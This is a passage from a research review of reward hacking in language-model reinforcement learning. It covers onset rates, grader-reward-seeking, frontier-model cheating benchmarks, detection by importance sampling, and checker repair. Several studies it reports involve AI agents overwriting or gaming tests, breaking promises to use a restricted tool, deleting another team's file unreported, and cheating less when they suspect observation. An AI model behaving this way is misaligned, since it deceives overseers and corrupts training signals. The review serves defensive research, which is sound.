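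Very easy tasks therefore have opposite effects in the two kinds of environment. With pass-or-fail tests, a hack scores no higher than an honest solution, so it has almost no advantage when most honest attempts succeed. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the task reward, so including "silver" still raised the total after the model had mastered the task. Many real scorers combine several components in this way, and easy tasks don't protect them from hacking.

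Two attempts to discourage the word "silver" backfired. A rule against the letter "v" led to more hacking. Prime Intellect thinks the rule made the task harder, leaving the bonus as the main way to improve. Another test used a prompt that forbade writing about metals or metallic colours. Half the responses contained "silver" by step 41 with this warning, compared with step 64 without it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the steps were 53 and 66. The Meta study's prompts all described the exploits, whereas this test compared a warning with no mention at all. Its results support the worry that naming an exploit to forbid it can speed up its discovery.

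Prime Intellect gives one figure for each configuration and doesn't report how much repeated runs vary. The difference between 47 and 51 steps may therefore be noise, though the difference between 38 and 77 probably isn't.

### When a higher baseline rate does not mean earlier hacking

*SimHack* has far more data on repeated runs. It covers 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, which produced over 19 million rollouts. In 305 of the runs, the model could overwrite run_tests() on LeetCode problems. In the other 20, it could pass by storing the answers to a few examples shown in the prompt.

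A higher rate of hacking before training did not necessarily mean an earlier onset. Some policies that hacked more at the start took substantially longer to reach the point where half of their rollouts hacked, and some that hacked very little got there quickly. Onset also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers split ten repeats of a recipe in half, the median onsets of the two halves differed by 24 percent on average.

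The order of the problems made a large difference, and starting with easy ones led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this is because the hard problems come at the end, when few honest solutions compete with whatever exploit the model has found. The table for a group of 16 is consistent with this explanation, since a lone hack is reinforced most strongly when every honest attempt fails.

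To find safer problem orders, the researchers built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve or hack each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict runs of the larger one. Its estimates of median onset were off by 11 percent on average, a smaller error than that of estimates from five real runs of the recipe being predicted. The four orders they chose with the simulator delayed onset by 97 percent on average, compared with four standard orders. Accuracy before onset was also slightly higher, so the delay did not come from learning less.

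Hacking began earlier with more rollouts per problem. The researchers attribute this to the greater chance of sampling a rare hack, but larger groups also reduce how far a lone hack moves the policy. A group of 64 rollouts is about four times as likely as a group of 16 to contain a very rare hack, while a lone hack in the larger group moves the policy only about half as far. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the average update toward the exploit therefore roughly doubles.

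The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may have mattered most. For the one test recipe with a lower learning rate, both the simulator and the real runs predicted the median onset with zero error. When a run never reaches 50 percent, *SimHack* records the last training step as the onset, so the most likely explanation is that these runs never reached 50 percent.

### Does the baseline rate predict onset?

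*SimHack* and Prime Intellect disagree less than they seem to. In the forest stories, Prime Intellect kept the model, prompt and training procedure the same and changed only the bonus word. Every use of the word earned the bonus, and all the words were easy to write. Under those conditions, the baseline rate predicted well how quickly the word became common, at least for rates above 1 percent. *SimHack* compares policies and recipes that also differ in other ways, and those differences can matter more than the baseline rate. For example, under the growth formula, an exploit that starts at 1 percent with half the advantage takes longer to dominate than one that starts at 0.1 percent with the full advantage.

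For the overwriting runs, *SimHack* also counts responses that rewrite the tests in a clearly harmful way but earn no reward because their program still fails. A policy that often makes such attempts has a high baseline hacking rate but, as *From Rebound to Remedy* found, may earn little reward from them at first.

Some exploits carry over to new problems better than others. In *SimHack*'s runs with visible examples, most of the programs that passed only the examples were at first ordinary wrong solutions, and clear cases of stored answers were much rarer. Stored answers still came to dominate, probably because storing the examples works on every problem, while a wrong algorithm that happens to pass on one is no help on the next. The simulator represents this by letting a reinforced hack on one problem raise the rate of hacking on others.

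Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) identify another influence in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a language-model judge's scores, plus a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a friendly closing phrase. They measured how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. The odds ratio in the table is above 1 if good answers had the feature more often than bad ones, and below 1 if less often.

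| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Health questions | Friendly closing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

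Within each task, features that accompanied good answers became usual sooner, although six runs are not many to establish a pattern. GRPO reinforces everything in a good response, so learning to answer well probably reinforced these features too. This resembles the leakage term of Moya and colleagues. In two further runs, the model never adopted the feature, which was a friendly closing for instructions in one and a fixed format for health questions in the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that both features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available. If so, an exploit can be rare enough that training ends before the model learns it.

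The three-part format also spread unusually slowly after its onset. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66 percent of attempts and the other features in at least 95 percent. Changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast the format spread, which suggests that the model's difficulty in producing it limited the speed. An exploit that takes several correct steps in code would probably spread slowly for the same reason.

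The baseline rate is therefore most useful for comparing exploits of similar difficulty under the same training recipe, and least useful when every measured rate is close to zero. All the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on the number game started with rates near zero, but after training some hacked almost always and others hardly ever.

### Learning what the grader accepts

A model that cannot see the tests can also learn from its rewards which programs pass. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* followed this process in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as it learned to solve competitive programming problems. The prompt contained only the problem. The tests were incomplete, and the always-equal object, the early exit and the configuration file could all defeat them.

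At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model the same set of finished programs. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how, if at all, it could pass the tests without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers.

Clear judgments about correctness became common at about step 27. At step 47, predictions of what the tests would accept became common, and at step 103, so did explanations of how a wrong program could pass. Hacking stayed above 25 percent of responses only from about step 164. Scores on these three questions also helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked in under 5 percent of responses, those that scored well on all three hacked 37 percent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those that scored badly.

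Training can apparently supply knowledge that the prior lacked. In one experiment, researchers blocked two of the three exploits available to a model that already hacked its reward. Whichever exploit remained, it appeared in about half or more of the responses within 60 steps. The model's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use rose. The researchers had not told the model about the change, so it could have learned of it only from the rewards.

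The evidence that this knowledge comes before hacking is weaker. Step 164 is when hacking became common, not when it began. In one of the paper's examples, the model submits an always-equal object at step 40 and describes it as a correct solution. By step 140, it writes that the same trick does not solve the problem but will pass the tests. The model evidently produced some rewarded hacks before it could explain them, and it may have learned to explain them from those hacks. The scores also reflect how clear and specific the answers were, and the judges had no test results to check the answers against.

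The model also started with some of the ability. Its combined score on the three questions was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it behaved honestly, and the researchers write that training "amplifies" the ability. It could also write an always-equal object without any documents or hints. Most likely, the model learned the tricks in pretraining and then learned during training that this grader accepts them.

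It is therefore puzzling that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues saw no sign of the same exploits when they trained a Qwen coding model of the same size without documents. The scoring may be part of the reason, because programs in the later study earned partial credit for each test they passed, which gave the model more information about the grader. The two studies also used different problems, and neither tested which difference mattered.

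A model can retain what it learns in this way after the flaw is fixed. At about step 180, when 40 percent of responses hacked, the researchers switched one copy of the model to a complete set of tests that no exploit could pass. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the combined score on the three questions barely moved. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Some of that speed probably came from starting at 3 percent instead of near zero. Still, a developer who took over this model after the repair would see a fairly low baseline rate of hacking and might not suspect that the model had already learned to beat the old tests.

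## Why a model that knows an exploit may not use it

The models that know the most about exploits often don't hack their reward the most, so knowledge alone doesn't decide whether a model hacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used none of the shortcuts in Thaman's standard tasks, although its training text must have covered many ways of fooling a test. The GPT-OSS models learned about three exploits from documents and still did not hack during training.

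The record over time also suggests that knowing more exploits does not necessarily make a model cheat more. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described increasingly sophisticated cheating by the most advanced models of that time, which changed tests or scoring code, often successfully, on tasks that METR had tried to make robust to cheating. Some of the leading models of late 2026 have presumably read more about exploits than their predecessors, yet they cheat in fewer than 5 percent of runs on a benchmark built to tempt them.

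The objection is that a model's propensity to cheat matters more than its knowledge of exploits. If so, a flawed reward could be safe even with a model that knows how to exploit it, as long as the model is disinclined to cheat and stays that way during training.

### Two models that find the same share of exploits

EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a separate secure checker tests whether a program that passed the flawed one actually works. One of the easiest exploits is adding a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected output from the same data it gives the program, so the program can change that data to a case whose answer it already has. Every problem description contains a clue to the flaw, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message.

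The team first trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. It varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. That gap overstates the hacking, because many of the programs that contributed to it were genuine attempts with bugs that the limited tests missed.

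The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

| Model | New exploits used when told to look | New exploits used without being told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

Dividing how often a model cheated unprompted by how often it found exploits on request gives a rough measure of its propensity to cheat. GPT-OSS used about seven in ten of the exploits it could find, and Qwen used fewer than one in seven. The two models were equally good at finding exploits on request, so that ability can't explain why GPT-OSS cheated at least five times as often unprompted.

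The 35 percent covers everything that helps a model find an exploit, including what it read in pretraining, what it learned from the 13 practised types and what it can deduce from the clues. The comparison separates these from propensity but doesn't show how much of the 35 percent was knowledge. The model can also infer from the instruction to look for exploits that one exists. Qwen may have cheated less without that instruction because it didn't suspect a flaw. A prompt that revealed the flaw without asking for an exploit would help test this.

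Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. It also made GPT-OSS cheat more often with new exploits without being prompted to. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen's weaker tendency to do this is related to how slowly it learned to hack under reinforcement learning.

Qwen3-4B learned to hack in most of its responses on the LeetCode problems, so that reluctance is not a fixed property of the Qwen 3 family. One possible reason for the difference is that a single exploit worked on every LeetCode problem, whereas EleutherAI spread 26 types of exploit over 750 problems, or about 29 problems per type if it divided them evenly. Reinforcing one exploit therefore helped with few of EleutherAI's other problems, unless the model picked up a general habit of cheating. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry such a habit from one coding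 problem to another.

### Measuring how far a model sides with its grader

EleutherAI compared different models, so it could not show whether reinforcement learning makes a single model more likely to use exploits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) compared checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. It measured reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

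Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may be following a narrow habit, without any representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns the highest score. Reward-seeking is therefore hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model trying to score well then acts the same as a model trying to do what the developers want.

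The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

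$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its alternative. $G_f$ means the documents describe a grader that prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other party prefers $\neg f$. Each rate is how often the model's outputs show $f$ relative to $\neg f$. The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other party, and 0 for one that ignores both.

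A single set of documents would not be enough, since a model might write more list comprehensions simply because the documents kept mentioning them, or because it inferred that users like them too. If the prompt states the preference instead, a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test in at least one case and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

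The o3 run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The gap, averaged over three features of coding style and 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other.

Another evaluation tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not complete the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

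| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents supplied the same beliefs to both checkpoints, so the large difference between the gaps must come from how the checkpoints responded. In the coding evaluations, the late checkpoint mostly did not respond more strongly to the other parties' preferences, as it would have if it had simply absorbed the documents better. This is good evidence that the tendency to follow a grader can grow during reinforcement learning, at least before safety training. The evidence comes from one run, and comparing checkpoints can't show whether rewarded exploits or ordinary successes caused the growth.

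Training on exploits seems able to widen the gap. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed far less, and Redwood had independently judged that the training had instilled hacking less thoroughly in that model.

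The late o3 checkpoint already broke its promise in nearly 90 percent of attempts before it read any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards completion changed that rate little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut it to 9 percent. A low rate of misbehaviour may reflect a belief that misbehaviour will not be rewarded, and the rate could rise again if that belief changed.

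### How often the newest models cheat

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, as a public record of its tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

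| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The comparison between Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 is especially relevant to the objection, because the newer model cheated less than a third as often but is unlikely to know fewer exploits.

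The samples are small. If each scenario has one variant, each model had about 125 runs, so a rate of 0.8 percent is roughly one run. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order among the leading models is uncertain. But the gap between them and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan's definition also covers more than exploits of a flawed score. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it filed no report. A model could therefore lower its rate by becoming more careful with other people's files, without becoming less likely to exploit a test.

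Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, although Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tests record how finished models behave but can't identify the cause of that behavior. Safety training may have made the newest models less inclined to cheat, their developers may have fixed flawed training tasks, or the models may complete more of the work honestly and so have less to gain from a shortcut. The models may also recognize that they are being tested.

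### Restraint that depends on the setting

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, looked at the last possibility by adding one sentence to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The sentence told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. The sentence removed none of Fable 5.2's knowledge of the exploit, so it must have changed the model's readiness to use it.

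This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They do not show that Fable 5.2 recognized Gray Swan's tests. But low cheating rates seem to depend on the benchmark. On another set of tempting tasks, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although both models' rate in Gray Swan's tests was 4.1 percent. Fable 5.2 also exploited real flaws in a task from TerminalBench, a public benchmark, after peralice raised the target score to make honest success harder.

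Some cheating is easy to miss. peralice at first took several of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grader errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, which changed what the solutions did. The UK AI Security Institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model that monitors its evaluations may miss some cases.

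Direct instructions can also change how often a model cheats. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from a file in the evaluation system. A measure he calls cheat propensity fell from 33.0 percent with this prompt to 8.5 percent with the strictest one, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

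Despite the average result, an instruction not to cheat increased cheating in four models. The kind of cheating also changed, with models searching the web less and probing the evaluation system more. Listing forbidden behaviours may have drawn the models' attention to some of them, as naming an exploit did in Prime Intellect's experiments.

Seeing another agent cheat can make an agent much more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six frontier models, that could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed.

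Part of that increase could come from knowledge, because the teammate's submission shows how to cheat. To test this, Vaid changed only the submission's label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", while a smaller majority copied one labelled "rejected". So what the agents could infer about the reward affected their behaviour, separately from knowing the method. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, while the rate was 32 percent for agents that had earlier seen only an empty record.

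### Whether reward can overcome a low propensity

Prompts and examples change a model's propensity to use an exploit only while they are in its context, but training can change it permanently. A low propensity lowers the exploit's baseline rate but not to zero, so the model may still use it often enough for a flawed reward to reinforce it. This is the main reply to the objection that a model may not use an exploit it knows.

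The model in the earlier example notices a flaw in the checking script in a tenth of its attempts and exploits it in a tenth of those cases. Suppose safety training makes it a hundred times less likely to exploit a flaw it has noticed. Its baseline rate of exploitation falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, so it needs about 6,900 attempts, instead of 69, for an even chance of using the exploit at least once. A run of 51,200 rollouts would still contain about five uses, and under the simple growth formula the exploit would take only about twice as long to reach half of all responses. To have an even chance of finishing the run without using the exploit, the model would have to exploit the flaw in no more than about one in 7,400 of the cases where it notices it.

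The growth formula assumes that the exploit keeps its advantage. The exploit may not keep it on tasks that the model usually solves honestly, and a rare exploit can then become even rarer under the condition that Moya and colleagues derived.

The clearest experimental support for the reply comes from the coding model that nearly stopped hacking after researchers repaired the tests, then quickly resumed when they restored the flawed ones. The Meta study also supports the reply, since prompts condemning the exploits did not prevent hacking in any of the models it tested. In both cases the models had recently encountered the exploit, either through earlier rewards or in a description in the prompt.

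Højmark and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a model's restraint will last. If a model behaves well because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, training against its misconduct may only correct its beliefs about which misconduct the grader punishes. A new training environment with a flawed test could then bring the exploit back, because the model would learn that the exploit is rewarded there. The o3 results are consistent with this argument but do not test it, because the team measured the checkpoints without training them on a newly flawed reward.

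EleutherAI's reinforcement-learning runs are evidence against the reply. The flawed checkers would have rewarded Qwen 3 for hacking throughout training, but it hardly learned to hack. Llama-3.1-8B also hardly ever hacked the number game, even after demonstrations of cheating. Both models may have sampled too few successful exploits for training to reinforce. Even so, a developer with a fixed training budget would still end up with a model that rarely hacks.

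These experiments used fairly small models, most of them with far less safety training than a commercial assistant. The British study of GPT-OSS came closest to a realistic test because its models had already completed OpenAI's training. They still learned to hack once the prompt described the exploits. It is unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do the same, since Gray Swan tested the finished models without training them further.

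## Testing a reward against an informed optimizer

A developer about to train a model on a set of tests would like to know beforehand whether the model will learn to cheat on them. Usually the only evidence is that some other model attempted the tasks and didn't cheat. That result depends on the model as much as on the tests, so a claim that a reward is robust should state at least the following:

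- **The policy.** Which model attempted the tasks, and at what stage of its training. Model families differ, as EleutherAI's results for GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 showed.
- **Its knowledge.** Whether documents, examples or the prompt had described exploits of this kind, and whether the model could read the tests.
- **Its instructions.** A model that is simply solving the tasks reveals how often it cheats. A model told to look for exploits reveals what it can find.
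- **The number of attempts.** This includes how many different tasks they covered and how hard those tasks were, since some models that never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks did so on harder versions.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, adds the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed.

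Some tests of a reward don't involve a policy. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes fuzzing the checker before training, which means feeding it many odd inputs to see which wrong answers it accepts. Fuzzing can show that a flaw exists, but not that a given policy will find it. Overall accuracy doesn't show this either. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges with accuracies of 97.9 and 93.3 percent. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63 percent of problems, while the other accepted it on 13 percent.

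### What 10,000 clean attempts rule out

Suppose a model makes 10,000 independent attempts and never hacks. The highest hacking rate that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

This is the 95 percent upper bound, and it is about $3/n$ for a large number $n$ of clean attempts. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a run of 51,200 rollouts would contain about 15 hacks even if training never made them more common. To bring the expected number below one, the developer would need about 153,600 clean attempts, three times the number of rollouts in the run.

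Large runs make the problem worse. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training on about 25,000 attempts per step. A test of 10,000 attempts covers less than half of one step. If the hack rate were at the upper bound, the first step would contain seven or eight hacks.

The attempts also have to cover enough tasks. If the 10,000 attempts are split into 16 at each of 625 tasks, and only one task in a thousand has an exploitable flaw, the test has a 54 percent chance of including no flawed task, and more attempts at the same tasks would not lower that chance.

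Whether 15 early hacks matter depends on how many a run can tolerate, which has to be measured for each training setup. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, each pattern that took over had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times, and none took over unless the policy's starting rate implied about two rewarded uses per step. A pattern absent from 4,000 attempts, about 5 percent of a run, would probably be rewarded fewer than 0.2 times per step at first, so 4,000 attempts were enough to find every pattern that could take over. But Prime Intellect's bonus word "Tuesday" started at about 0.2 uses per step and appeared in nearly half of all responses by step 100.

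### Estimating rates too low to count

The frequency of a rare behaviour can also be estimated without counting occurrences. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used the probabilities a model assigns to particular outputs to predict the frequency of harmful outputs that never appeared in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query in a sample, then extrapolates to unseen queries. Both forecast the behaviour of a fixed model, but a policy keeps changing during training.

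In April 2026, EleutherAI tried to detect exploits during training while they were still too rare to count. It used importance sampling, a method that makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some exploits and saved copies along the way. This was the subject model, whose exploit rate they wanted to estimate on other exploits. They used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning because it was cheaper and more predictable.
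2. They fine-tuned a second copy, the donor model, on the exploits reserved for testing. Its examples went straight from the question to the exploit, with no reasoning in between.
3. They let the donor reason before answering. It still produced exploits about 34 percent of the time, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention. Because the fine-tuning had not touched the reasoning directly, the text should still look natural to the subject model.
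4. They placed the opening words of this reasoning at the start of the subject model's own reasoning and let it continue.

For one problem, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E(x_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the borrowed opening and $x_i$ is the subject model's completion. $E$ is 1 if the completion is a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. $p$ is the probability that the subject writes the opening, and $q$ is the probability that the donor does. If the donor writes an opening 1 percent of the time and the subject writes it once in a million attempts, each exploit that follows it counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

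The researchers compared the estimates with the rates they measured by sampling the subject model without any borrowed text.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The formula is correct on average, but the donor seldom wrote the openings that most often led the subject model to an exploit, and a few heavily weighted samples dominated each estimate. This sampling noise also explains the impossible rates above 100 percent. The error at checkpoint 1 would be serious in practice. For a run of 51,200 rollouts, the estimate implies almost no chance of a single exploit, while the measured rate implies about 15 exploits,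 though that rate is based on only two observed exploits.

The slope of the early estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope to predict which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10 percent of responses. It scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every type that emerged ranked above every type that did not. The predictions scored 0.90 using the earliest checkpoints and 1.00 when one more checkpoint was added. With openings written by Claude, the scores were 0.27 and 0.52.

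EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test. Of the ten cases where no exploit emerged, eight came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that were not. Predicting which exploits will emerge within one reinforcement-learning run is harder. *SimHack* comes closer to doing this, but it needs several completed runs to learn from.

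### Exploits that begin as accidents

The underestimates had an informative cause. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the subject model's unprompted exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits found | Share with no such word in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

Most of the early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the flawed checker accepted. The donor's openings all pointed towards deliberate cheating, so they did not cover this more common route. A word search can miss intentions expressed in other words, and four exploits are very few. Still, the drop between checkpoints 15 and 44 is large.

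This limits any test that looks for deliberate cheating. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of intent would miss most of these early exploits, and an evaluator who asks the model to cheat and studies what it tries might miss them too. Training rewards an accidental exploit as much as a planned one, so a test should also check results, for instance by running every accepted program through a second, stricter checker.

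### Starting the search from the policy itself

An adversarial test trains or instructs a model to find flaws in the reward before the real training begins. The choice of model matters because testers with different priors tend to try different things. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts its tester, called the Hacker, from the same fine-tuned model as the policy that will later be trained. Reinforcement learning then rewards the Hacker for scoring highly on a fixed reward model and for escaping detection by a second network, the Auditor, which learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. In the real training run, the Auditor lowers the reward of any response that resembles an exploit.

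Because the Hacker is trained, the search can reach exploits that the starting model almost never produces and that sampling alone would miss. But it is only one search with a fixed budget, and the real training run may lead to different exploits. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal activity, and it took about 72 hours on eight GPUs with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

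Xiaomi's team used an agent to search its coding environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, guided by examples from earlier training. The agent found many routes that were new to the team, and each round of repairs exposed more. The team stopped when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment, but it kept auditing during training because the policy might discover shortcuts the agent had missed. A grader that set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero helped keep them below 2 percent of attempts throughout, which could still mean nearly 500 hacks in each step of 25,000 attempts.

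### What a less informed tester misses

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much a test result depends on the tester's information. They first had one model attack a checker and another propose a repair, repeating the cycle until the attacker failed or the budget ran out. Stronger models then attacked the repaired checkers. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line problems.

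| Information given to the attacker | Original checkers | Repaired checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 5.2% |
| The checker's source code | 99.3% | 63.1% |

The contrast was sharper on 53 tasks that involve speeding up programs for graphics processors. Opus 5 never beat the repaired checkers in 159 attempts without their source code, which by the earlier calculation gives an upper bound of about 2 percent on the success rate of an attacker that cannot read the checker. The bound did not hold when Opus 5 had the source code, and it succeeded 81 percent of the time.

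These rates are for models that are trying to cheat, so they do not predict how often a policy would cheat during ordinary training. They do show that a test can find no exploits because the tester doesn't know enough. But on the repaired Terminal Bench checkers, the attacker given a list of documented exploits did worse than the one given no extra information, perhaps because it spent its attempts on tricks that no longer worked.

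A weaker model can still be a useful tester if it is well informed. GPT-5.6 Luna, which attacked the Terminal Bench checkers during repair, was weaker than the models in the final evaluation, but it could read the source code. When Zeng and colleagues took away Luna's access, Opus 5, with the source code, beat the resulting checkers 91 percent of the time instead of 63 percent.

### Repairing the reward

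A developer who finds an exploit can repair the reward, remove examples of the exploit from the training data, or limit how far training searches. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of such interventions, sets the sensible standard that the resulting model should hack no more, and solve no fewer problems, than one trained in an environment without the loophole.

Repair is the only one of the three that removes the flaw, and it can have few drawbacks. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports that during reinforcement learning a policy filled its answers with increasingly complex code, which confused the language model that judged them. Adding one style check stopped this. Thaman's stricter environments likewise removed most exploits with almost no drop in tasks solved.

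After a repair, the optimizer may also find a different hack. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the winning pattern blocked, and a different pattern took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. This is a reason to search for hacks again after each repair rather than repair once. When Zeng and colleagues collected attacks first and repaired each checker once, attacks by Opus 5 with the source code still succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent after repeated rounds.

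Careless repairs also reject honest solutions. Zeng and colleagues accepted a repair only if a reviewer approved it, known honest solutions still passed, and a fresh model could still solve the task. Opus 5 then solved 91 percent of the tasks honestly, about as many as before the repairs. Without these safeguards, it solved 71 percent. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a new one that needed an extra file would have failed.

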